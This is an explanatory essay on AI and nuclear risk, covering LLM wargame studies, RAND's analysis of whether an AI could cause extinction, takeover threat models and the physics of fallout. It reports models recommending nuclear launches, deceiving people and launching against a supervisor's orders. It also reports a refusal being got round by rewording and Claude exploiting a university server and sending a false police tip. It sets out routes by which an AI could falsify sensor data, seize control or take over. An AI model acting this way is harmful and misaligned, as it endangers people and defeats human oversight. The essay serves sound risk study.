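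*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests a scenario whose rules favour a launch even more strongly. A model advises a country whose leaders expect it to win. The enemy has no nuclear weapons, it is the final round, and a launch guarantees victory with no retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already certain to win. It had recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers, so a single figure for its willingness to use nuclear weapons would mean very little.

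### The nuclear taboo

Political scientists such as Nina Tannenwald argue that a moral taboo, as well as fear of retaliation, has kept countries from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne found little sign of this taboo in his models, which mostly discussed nuclear strikes as a practical tool. They were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But they treated all-out war differently. Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never attacked them, and GPT-5.2 tried to keep its strikes away from population centres. Jensen and colleagues consider their results consistent with the taboo because every model nearly always avoided nuclear use, although the models were much less reluctant to make nuclear threats. Both studies found threats far more common than the most extreme attacks, so they agree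 more than their headline figures suggest.

One explanation for the missing taboo is the text the models were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn from the threats without being exposed to those doubts.

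Payne anticipates a related objection, that his scenario merely prompted the models to re-enact the Cold War. He argues that if it had, they would have been careful, as the real leaders were. But the models could have been imitating Cold War theorists rather than leaders, so his argument doesn't fully answer the objection. Models can fall back on their training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

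Touchent's experiment suggests that a model can have something like the taboo without always applying it. The experiment includes newer models than Payne's, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and uses the same question in several languages.

| Share of runs ending in a launch | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, losing badly | 90% | 43% |
| Opus 4.6, level or winning | 0% | 0% |
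| Sonnet 4.6, losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% |

The prompts never mentioned civilians or morality, but Sonnet brought them up in most of its Japanese answers when it was winning. It did so less often in English. One of the 13 English runs that used moral language ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent cannot show that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasons and its decision together. Translation of the prompt does not seem to be the whole explanation for the difference between languages, because launches fell from 93 to 37 per cent when Touchent kept the prompt in English and switched only the language of Sonnet's reasoning from English to Japanese. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

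### An adviser, or a machine with launch authority

All of these results come from particular versions of models, and developers have since released newer ones. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people take the same test, so the results have no human baseline. League and Dawson note that human players also have a bias towards action in wargames. A general told to win Payne's game by turn 15 might also have used a tactical nuclear weapon. Panda and Reddie are right that games played only by models give evidence about models and very little about human leaders.

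The most useful finding for anyone considering an AI adviser is that the models' advice varied from run to run. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one run out of five, an official who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of receiving that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of receiving it at least once. Someone who already wanted to escalate could keep asking until the model recommended it. The effects of deadlines and framing are also a concern, because frightened people are likely to describe a crisis in urgent terms.

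These simulations don't show how much a model's advice would sway a leader, because a program scored the models' choices and no president weighed them against other advice. Jensen and colleagues leave this question to future work, and add that a working system with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave differently from the bare models they tested.

The games are much weaker evidence of how an AI with the authority to launch would behave. Payne's games and the benchmark's escalation scenarios began with a crisis already under way, so they cannot show how often such a system would start a war in ordinary times. The prompts described the situation in words, whereas a launch system would have to judge conflicting sensor data. The answers had no real consequences, and calling the exercise a game can change them. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because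 several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Their refusal might be a real safeguard, but a change of wording could get round it.

The tests also gave the models their goals, so they reveal little about whether an AI would start a war for reasons of its own. An experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025), which covered 12 models including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, comes closer to the question of launch authority. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, models deceived people without being instructed to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. These were also simulations, but for a machine that could really launch, disobeying an order to hold fire would be a more serious fault than recommending a strike in a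 game that rewards it.

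## Could a hostile AI use nuclear weapons to end humanity? The RAND study and its critics

In the crisis simulations, researchers gave the models both a crisis and a goal. They did not test an AI that had set out to wipe out humanity and had found a way to launch missiles. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined that case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) and concluded that even such an AI would probably fail if it relied on nuclear weapons.

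Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered, and they tried to prove this wrong. They asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human being as success.

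The RAND researchers examined three means of attack: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusions. On nuclear war, they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". They could not rule out extinction by disease. Mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases seemed to them a true extinction threat, though they could not tell what part AI would play in it.

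One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but no number of failed scenarios can prove it. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar, which a plan with a one in ten chance of killing everyone would not meet. Critics object that the team never explained why a very capable AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair objection to the study's general conclusion, but it weakens the finding on nuclear weapons less, because that finding depends mostly on how many warheads exist and what they can do.

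### Three routes to a launch

The most direct route in the study is for a government to give AI a role in nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes some obstacles to this. An enemy could try to manipulate such a system with false data, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI resist that. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

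An AI could instead deceive the people who have the authority to launch. RAND separates "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as falsified sensor data. The hard kind would resemble the false alarm of 1979, which officers caught because the satellites and radars showed nothing. An intelligent attacker would know about this check and try to falsify the satellite and radar data together. Cross-checking two independent sensors protects well against accidents, but much less well against an attacker who can tamper with both.

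The remaining route is unauthorised control. RAND expects an AI would attempt this through computer networks, at a future time when nuclear safeguards were weak.

Deception and unauthorised control would lead to different wars. An AI that tricked one president into launching would not choose the targets. Russia and the United States would mostly fire at each other, and many countries would not be hit. To aim for extinction, the AI would need to choose the targets itself, which would require control of the weapons in several countries. The study treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and is reassuring only in concluding that the resulting war would leave survivors.

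### Why every warhead would still leave survivors

Vermeer's argument assumes the worst case, in which an AI fires every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all. This assumption favours the AI, because most of those warheads are retired or in storage, and somebody would have to retrieve and mount them.

Even if an AI detonated every nuclear warhead in the world, the explosions could not reach everyone. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or about 12,200 per warhead, the area of a circle with a radius of 62 kilometres. A 475-kiloton warhead, at the top of the American range, would knock down most houses within roughly 6 kilometres. If every warhead were that powerful and no two blast areas overlapped, the blasts would cover about 1 per cent of the land.

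This arithmetic is a good argument against extinction, but it does little to rule out mass death, because more than half of all people live in towns and cities, which take up only a few per cent of the land. An attacker who aimed at people could therefore kill a very large share of them with blast and fire alone.

For everyone else, the danger would come from fallout and the loss of sunlight. Vermeer writes that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and that an AI aiming at the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But less ash than that could still ruin harvests for years, and scientists dispute how much soot burning cities would send up. The study's case is therefore strongest on the explosions themselves and depends on other people's research for the famine that would follow. Vermeer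 writes that a nuclear war started by AI would "probably" not kill every human being.

### The four abilities

RAND found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the three methods, and that it would fail if it lacked one of them:

1. an objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching missiles;
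3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The need for all four makes extinction less likely, but how much less depends on whether they are independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of arising, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. They are probably linked, because an AI that was very good at planning might be able to deceive people, break into computers and organise its own upkeep. The chance of all four could therefore be much closer to the chance of the least likely one. Vermeer accepts that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

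Real systems now provide some evidence on these abilities, and it is strongest for persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy questions in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

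The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so the truth may not protect a leader from disinformation. The AI's effect mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later.

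A nuclear crisis might last only an hour, so it would matter little that the effects of persuasion fade. But moving a stranger a few points on a policy question is far easier than convincing an officer to break launch procedure, and a president would also hear from advisers and warning teams. Persuasion might help an AI more in the years before an attack, when it could talk many people into small favours, such as installing a device or renting a warehouse, without any of them learning the purpose.

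There is less evidence on whether AI can control outside systems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model hit an error while using a university's online analysis tool, then found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run its own commands and finish its calculations. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

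None of these models was trying to hurt anyone, so the incidents are not evidence that an AI would aim for extinction. They show that a model can break into a computer as a side effect of an ordinary task. The false tip was submitted on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, so an AI's action can also go unnoticed for ten weeks even when the AI makes no particular effort to hide it. A missile silo is much better protected than a public website, because launch orders depend on authentication codes and protected links.

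Independent reviewers still think the present danger is low. According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning alone over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low. METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

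METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or to training in good behaviour, so its agreement will become less reassuring as the models improve. Anthropic's report also did not single out nuclear war. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's three threats as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, though the list was not meant to be complete.

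There is no comparable evidence for the fourth ability, running without people. No AI system today could keep its own power supply going for long.

### Control first, extinction later

Critics who study existential risk think RAND asked the wrong question. They argue that people who seize power rarely kill all their subjects, but use enough force to end resistance. An AI could do the same, and once in charge it could cause human extinction by any means, over centuries if necessary.

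Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or 0.013 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, and a few nuclear weapons on large cities could kill that many.

The example does not support such a precise ratio. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops had already reached Rotterdam, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch government had left for London, and Dutch forces overseas kept fighting after the surrender. Britain did not surrender in the following months, although German bombing killed about 43,000 people there, around 0.09 per cent of the population. The Soviet Union won its war with Germany despite losing about 27 million people, roughly one in seven.

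The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 and Britain did not, mostly because the German army was on Dutch soil. An AI that destroyed a few cities would need something similar, either robots or human collaborators, to make frightened people obey. The Dutch also had reason to think that most of them would survive an occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all eventually would have much less reason to give in, so the AI would have to hide its aim or make a promise that people trusted. It would also face many governments at once, several of which could fire nuclear weapons at its data centres.

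The critics' underlying point holds even though their example is a bad one. Much of RAND's case rests on how hard it is to reach isolated communities, which is a serious obstacle only for an attacker in a hurry. An AI that had ruled for fifty years could take its time finding them. RAND's scenarios also require the AI to be able to run without people by the time it attacks. An AI that took control first could develop that ability afterwards with human help, and keep people working in its power stations until it had machines to replace them.

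But the AI would first have to gain control of the world, and the critics do not show how it would do so. They admit that the argument is speculative. If the AI had to hold power for decades, people would also have many chances to discover the plan and resist. RAND's finding that nuclear weapons alone would probably not cause extinction is compatible with the critics' claim that an AI might need only a few of them.

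Vermeer and the critics disagree more sharply about policy. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The critics think waiting to see what happens is irresponsible. A reader could accept all of RAND's findings about warheads and still side with the critics, because the case for caution also rests on the risks of wars that kill billions and of losing control of AI.

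### What a nuclear war would do to the AI

An AI that started a nuclear war would be attacking its own supply lines. It would run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, next to Washington, one of the most likely targets. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that print their finest patterns come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could also damage power grids far from any ground strike.

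A nuclear war could shut down a data centre without a warhead hitting it. RAND, as quoted in The Sociable, judged that if disease killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need fuel deliveries and repair crews, and backup generators usually hold enough diesel for a few days.

Even if an AI got past that problem with a few well-protected sites that had their own solar panels, its chips would still wear out. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, an invented but not extreme rate, and nothing replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years and nine-tenths in about twenty-two. In that time, the AI would have to rebuild chip manufacturing, one of the most complicated industries in the world, from ruins.

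Nuclear war therefore looks like a very bad choice for an AI with long-term plans, but there are serious exceptions. An AI about to be switched off might have nothing to lose. One whose only goal was to kill people, perhaps because a person had given it that goal, might not care whether it survived, although RAND thinks it would have to outlast the war to achieve that goal. An AI could also misjudge how far a war would spread. It might start a limited one to distract or weaken the governments trying to contain it, and then fail to stop the escalation.

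Threatening to use the weapons would harm the AI far less than using them. If it controlled some missiles, it could demand that people leave its data centres alone, and the power stations would keep running for as long as people complied. Such a threat is closer to what the critics have in mind than a full nuclear war is, and it needs fewer warheads. But it would reveal the AI while it still depended on the people it was threatening, who could cut off its power if they were willing to risk the attack.

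### Robots, and why the stories use disease

Robots could remove the AI's dependence on human workers, but they would need to mine and refine metals, run power stations, make chips and build more robots, as well as swap parts in data centres. Once the whole chain worked without people, their numbers could grow quickly. Starting from 10,000 robots, a workforce that doubled every year would pass a billion in about seventeen years, or in a little over four years if it doubled every three months.

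Robots would make people less useful to the AI, but they wouldn't make nuclear war much more attractive, because they would need factories, which would burn in a nuclear war. Such a war would suit the AI only if it had enough industry in places that nobody would target, or that it could keep off the target lists. In most cases, robots would give the AI more reason to choose a weapon that kills people and leaves machines intact.

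That is probably why published takeover stories tend to use disease. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the AI builds up a robot economy and then releases biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors. The takeover story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also uses an engineered disease. A disease would leave the power grid standing, at least at first, and would not require access to any country's missiles. Its source might also be hard to trace, whereas satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes.

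Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a combination of pathogens could kill close to 100 per cent, but communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find a way to reach them. RAND argues that spreading disease and hunting survivors would require human helpers or generally capable robots. Critics reply that an AI could hire people who did not know what their work was for, and that existing drones might be good enough.

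Nuclear weapons could be more dangerous as a second attack. RAND notes that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at any remaining population centres. To kill eight billion people with 12,187 warheads, each would have to kill about 656,000. If disease had already killed 99 per cent, 80 million people would remain, or about 6,600 for each warhead. These averages understate the difficulty, because the survivors of a pandemic would often be on islands and remote farms, where a warhead might reach only a handful of people. But towns that had survived by isolating themselves would be easy targets. The study's conclusion about nuclear weapons therefore applies only when they are used alone.

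### Survivors who still have an enemy

The usual argument that civilisation could recover from a nuclear war assumes that the war ends. Radiation levels drop, the soot clears, and survivors can plant crops and reopen workshops without anyone trying to stop them. They have time to try again if their first attempt fails. These assumptions may not hold if an AI started the war and is still running afterwards.

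A small risk that persists can be far more dangerous in the long run than a larger one that fades, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after an ordinary nuclear war the survivors face a 5 per cent risk of extinction in the first year, and that the risk halves every year after that. Their chance of never going extinct from this cause is about 90 per cent. Now suppose that an AI poses a risk of only 1 per cent a year, but that the risk never falls. The chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving three centuries is 5 per cent.

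The AI might not bother to hunt survivors. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* considers an argument from forecasters that people in remote places would be safe because they posed no threat. The argument holds only if those people do not start to rebuild civilisation. Discussions of nuclear war usually treat survival and recovery together, but here trying to recover could get people killed. A few thousand fishermen might live undisturbed for generations, while a town that restored its electricity and radio would attract the AI's attention.

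AISafety.info itself argues that the forecasters overlook the AI's side effects. A blast has a limited radius and a disease eventually reaches people who are immune, but an industry that keeps doubling has no such limit on Earth. It could cover the land with factories and power stations or overheat the planet with waste heat. People would die because the AI's plans didn't require a habitable planet. This contradicts RAND's claim that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it. That claim is reasonable for the three kinds of attack RAND considered, but AISafety.info is describing what might happen after an AI had already won.

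In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, there is a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. Greenblatt also expects that such a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time. The estimates cover takeover by any means and are not specific to nuclear war.

| Cause of death after or during a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
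|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AIs' industry | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that actively want to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Most of the extinction risk in the table comes from industry, which would kill people without anyone setting out to exterminate humanity. Greenblatt thinks people would often survive this, because keeping them alive might delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least that much motivation at about 85 per cent, and the chance that it exists and is enough to save people at about 70 per cent. The motivation could be kindness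 or the expectation that someone else would reward the AI for sparing people.

This is the most disputable step. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Under Greenblatt's other assumptions, that would cut the chance of slight concern saving people to about 10 per cent, from about 70. No experiment can settle which figure is closer to the truth, and Redwood Research presents the notes as low-effort and very speculative. *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the opposing case by questioning why an AI would leave clever opponents behind it. A commenter there puts the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

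An AI's slight concern for people would protect them least in a nuclear war. Greenblatt thinks such concern could prevent deaths from industrial growth, which an AI could avoid with little sacrifice, but would rarely stop it from killing people whose deaths helped it to win. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to take over without violence, and an AI with only partial control might exterminate people who still threatened it. An AI desperate enough to start a nuclear war would be one of these weaker AIs. It would also be the least likely to have an independent industry, and so the most likely to stop working when the power failed.

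If the AI did stop, the survivors would face hunger and disorder, as they would after an ordinary nuclear war, but no opponent. If it kept a working industry, they would have to destroy it before it outgrew them. Human economies that grow by 3 per cent a year take about 23 years to double, while even a slow robot industry might double every few years. The survivors' best chance would come early, while the AI had few factories and its robots were outnumbered, but they would also be hungriest and least organised then.

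## How long fallout lasts, from Castle Bravo to the cobalt bomb

People who survived the explosions of a nuclear war would then have to survive fallout, the radioactive material that settles out of the air. Fallout would determine how long they had to stay under cover and which land they could use. It is better understood than most other effects of a nuclear war because governments carried out 528 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1945 and 1980, and scientists could measure the fallout.

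### How fallout forms

When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave fragments called fission products. Most of these are radioactive and give off gamma rays, which pass easily through clothes and thin walls. If a bomb explodes near the ground, its fireball sucks up soil and vaporises it, and the fission products end up inside grains of debris as the cloud cools. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Radiological Dose Assessments*, count whatever lands within 24 hours as local fallout. Its grains, most of them large enough to see, carry about half of the radioactivity from a ground burst. *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout* describes a secondary hazard close to the explosion, where neutrons from the bomb make the ground radioactive.

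The other half of the radioactivity sticks to particles too fine to fall quickly. In the lower atmosphere they drift until rain washes them out, usually within a month. In the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, they can stay up for years. By the time this global fallout lands, it has lost most of its radioactivity and spread thinly over much of the planet.

A bomb that explodes high enough picks up almost no soil, so nearly all of its radioactivity becomes global fallout. The minimum height is about

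870 × Y⁰·⁴ metres,

where Y is the yield in megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT equivalent). That is 870 metres for a one-megaton bomb and about 170 metres for the 16-kiloton Hiroshima bomb, which exploded at around 600 metres. Fallout therefore played only a small part in the deaths there.

An air burst knocks down more of a city, but breaking open a missile silo takes an explosion close to the ground. An attack on silos in empty prairie could therefore produce more local fallout than air bursts over large cities.

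Fallout can also travel far without being dangerous when it arrives. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023) finds that material from the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, reached 46 American states within ten days.

### Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954

The worst fallout from an American test came from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would not react. The bomb pulverised the coral beneath it, and the wind carried the debris east. In an area of about 18,000 square kilometres, a little smaller than Wales, people would have needed shelter or evacuation to be sure of surviving.

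Sixty-four people were on the main island of Rongelap, an atoll about 170 kilometres from the Castle Bravo test. White ash began to fall on them within hours, and the Americans did not evacuate them until two days later. By then, each had received roughly 1.5 to 2 grays from radiation outside the body. A gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of body weight. Pittock and colleagues put a lethal dose at about 4.5 grays within two days, or 6 grays over several weeks. The islanders suffered nausea, skin burns and hair loss, but none died in the first weeks. Fallout on the atoll's uninhabited northern islands was heavy enough to kill. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died six months later.

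Radioactive iodine in food and water gave the islanders' thyroid glands much higher doses, especially in children, and many later developed thyroid tumours. Land, Bouville and colleagues (2010) based *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout* on doses reconstructed for every atoll where people had lived. Researchers on the wider project estimated that the tests would cause about 170 cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese, in addition to the roughly 10,600 they would have had anyway.

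American officials let the people of Rongelap go home in 1957. The islanders came to distrust assurances that the atoll was safe, and in 1985 they left again on a Greenpeace ship. Later resettlement efforts produced new buildings but few residents, and the official population in 2021 was zero. Rongelap shows that people may not resettle a place even long after its fallout has stopped being an immediate threat to life.

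### The decay rule, and two weeks in a shelter

Fission products are a mixture of many isotopes, or varieties of atom, that decay at different speeds. The short-lived ones give off the most radiation and disappear first, so the danger falls steeply and then more slowly. If R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after t hours is roughly

R(t) = R₁ × t⁻¹·²

The dose rate from fallout drops to about a tenth each time the number of hours since the explosion increases sevenfold. An hour after the explosion, a place with very heavy fallout might have a dose rate of 1,000 roentgens an hour. (A roentgen measures gamma radiation in air and corresponds to a dose of about one rad for a person standing there.) The rate would fall to about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks.

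The dose a person accumulates between hours a and b is the area under this curve:

D = 5 × R₁ × (a⁻⁰·² − b⁻⁰·²)

Someone who stayed outdoors from the first hour would receive a lethal 450 roentgens in about 36 minutes and about 3,440 roentgens over two weeks. The next five and a half months would add only about 630, so around 85 per cent of the six-month dose would come in the first two weeks.

Shelter divides these doses by a protection factor. *Radioactive Fallout* (Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson, 1986) gives factors of 2 to 3 for normal life in and out of buildings, 10 to 20 for a basement, and up to 10,000 for a specially built shelter.

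| Where the person spends the first two weeks | Dose in those two weeks | Dose by six months, if outdoors after that |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 3,440 | 4,070 |
| Basement (factor of 10) | 340 | 970 |
| Good shelter (factor of 100) | 34 | 660 |

*Doses in roentgens, for a place with 1,000 roentgens an hour after one hour.*

Two weeks is a common figure for how long to shelter, but it would not be enough here. A person who left a good shelter then and lived outdoors would receive about 320 roentgens in the first month. The body repairs some of the damage when a dose is spread out, but this dose would still be dangerous. It would be safer to leave the area, or to spend two hours a day outside and the rest in a basement. The second option would cut the dose for those five and a half months from 630 roentgens to about 110. Where the fallout was a tenth as heavy, every figure in the table would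 be a tenth as large, and two weeks would be a reasonable rule.

The formula assumes that all the fallout has landed by the first hour, but it can keep arriving for many hours. The formula also ignores rain, which washes some of the fallout into the soil. Shapiro and colleagues treat the formula as valid for about six months. After that, the radiation drops faster than the formula predicts for a few years, until caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, accounts for most of what remains.

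### What gets into food and water

Once the gamma rays from the ground have weakened, much of the danger comes from particular isotopes that people eat and drink.

| Isotope | Half-life | Main route to people | Where it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | Grass to cows' milk; surface water | Thyroid gland |
| Strontium-90 | 29 years | Soil to grain, vegetables and milk; water | Bones |
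| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Soil to plants, meat and milk | Muscle and other soft tissue |

Iodine-131 is a problem mainly in the first few months. After 80 days, or ten half-lives, only about a thousandth is left, so people could avoid most of it by drinking stored water and turning fresh milk into cheese to eat later. They couldn't wait out strontium and caesium in the same way, because a tenth of the caesium would still be there after a century. Crops and animals absorb both, because living things handle strontium like calcium and caesium like potassium.

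Pittock and colleagues expect iodine to be the main contaminant in rivers and lakes for the first few months, and strontium after that. Well water would be clean at first, though hard to pump without power. Some of it could later become contaminated for decades, at levels that would give people small doses of radiation but might exceed today's drinking-water standards. Hungry survivors would probably accept that risk.

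The internal doses are much less certain than the external ones. Pittock and colleagues rely on a rough estimate by the physicist Joseph Rotblat. He thought food and drink would add about 20 per cent to the external dose from local fallout and roughly double the dose from material that came down over the first month.

### Attacks on missile silos

The heaviest ground bursts of a large war would hit missile silos, and estimates of the deaths have depended greatly on the assumed height of the explosions. In the 1970s, the US secretary of defence told Congress that an attack on American silos might kill 15,000 to 25,000 people. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who reviewed the calculation, recalls in Scientific American's *What Would It Mean to 'Absorb' a Nuclear Attack?* that the Pentagon had assumed explosions too high to cause any fallout. Drell and von Hippel (1976) describe another Pentagon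 calculation, which assumed a one-megaton warhead on each of 1,054 silos and estimated about 800,000 civilian deaths, even with extensive civil defence.

Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* reports that Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues have since used real weather from each day of 2021 to simulate an 800-kiloton warhead exploding at each of 450 American silos. In these simulations, radiation in the first four days killed 1.4 million people on average, but the toll ranged from 340,000 with the winds of 1 July to 4.6 million with those of 2 December. Philippe warns that deaths could double if people had no suitable shelter. Most North Americans live where the chance of an outdoor dose above 1 gray is about 1 per cent, but the chance of a lethal dose is much higher for people close to the silos.

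China is building three large silo fields. Philippe and Stepanov (2023) find in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* that fallout from strikes on them could deliver lethal doses hundreds of kilometres away.

Dangerous fallout from smaller weapons doesn't travel nearly as far. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* models a hundred 15-kiloton ground bursts along the border between Ukraine and Russia, where about 30 million people live. Outdoor doses of 5 sieverts or more extend about 26 kilometres downwind of each explosion. (For gamma rays, one sievert equals one gray.) About 170,000 people would be in those areas if the population were spread evenly, but a plume that crossed a city would reach far more.

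### Far from any target

The most detailed public estimates of worldwide doses are forty years old. Pittock and colleagues estimated the gamma dose a person would receive over fifty years after a war of about 5,000 megatons, assuming no shelter and no weathering. The average was 10 to 20 rads in the northern hemisphere and 0.5 to 1 rad in the southern. Doses were highest between 30 and 50 degrees north, at 20 to 60 rads, and hotspots in the northern hemisphere could reach six to eight times the hemisphere's average. They thought the figures were accurate to within a factor of two for a given war.

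Natural background radiation gives a person about 12 rads over the same fifty years. The fallout would therefore give people in the worst-affected band two to five times their normal dose, which would cause cancer but arrive far too slowly to cause radiation sickness. Multiplying doses by populations gives about 60 billion person-rads, or 600 million person-sieverts. If each sievert carries a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer, the usual rule of thumb, about 30 million people would die over several decades, and contaminated food could perhaps double that number. Scientists dispute whether the rule holds at low doses, and many of the people counted would die of something else first.

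The ground would stay contaminated too. The strontium estimates in the same study imply about 50,000 to 60,000 becquerels (atomic decays per second) of caesium-137 per square metre across northern mid-latitudes. After the Chernobyl accident, officials classed land above 37,000 becquerels per square metre as contaminated, and millions of people went on living on it.

The US National Academy of Sciences had found considerably lower doses in 1975, even though it assumed a bigger war of 10,000 megatons. Pittock and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the Academy's assumption of mostly 1- or 5-megaton warheads, which throw their debris into the stratosphere, where it decays for longer before landing. The Academy also left out local fallout.

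Warheads and arsenals have both shrunk since then. One of the wars that Pittock and colleagues studied used 5,300 megatons. To match that, the 4,012 warheads deployed today would have to average 1.3 megatons each, nearly three times the yield of the largest warhead on an American missile. But smaller warheads cause more fallout per megaton. When Pittock and colleagues divided the 5,300 megatons among 13,250 warheads instead of 6,235, the dose in the worst band rose from 33 rads to 64. Doses from a war today might therefore be in the same range as the old estimates.

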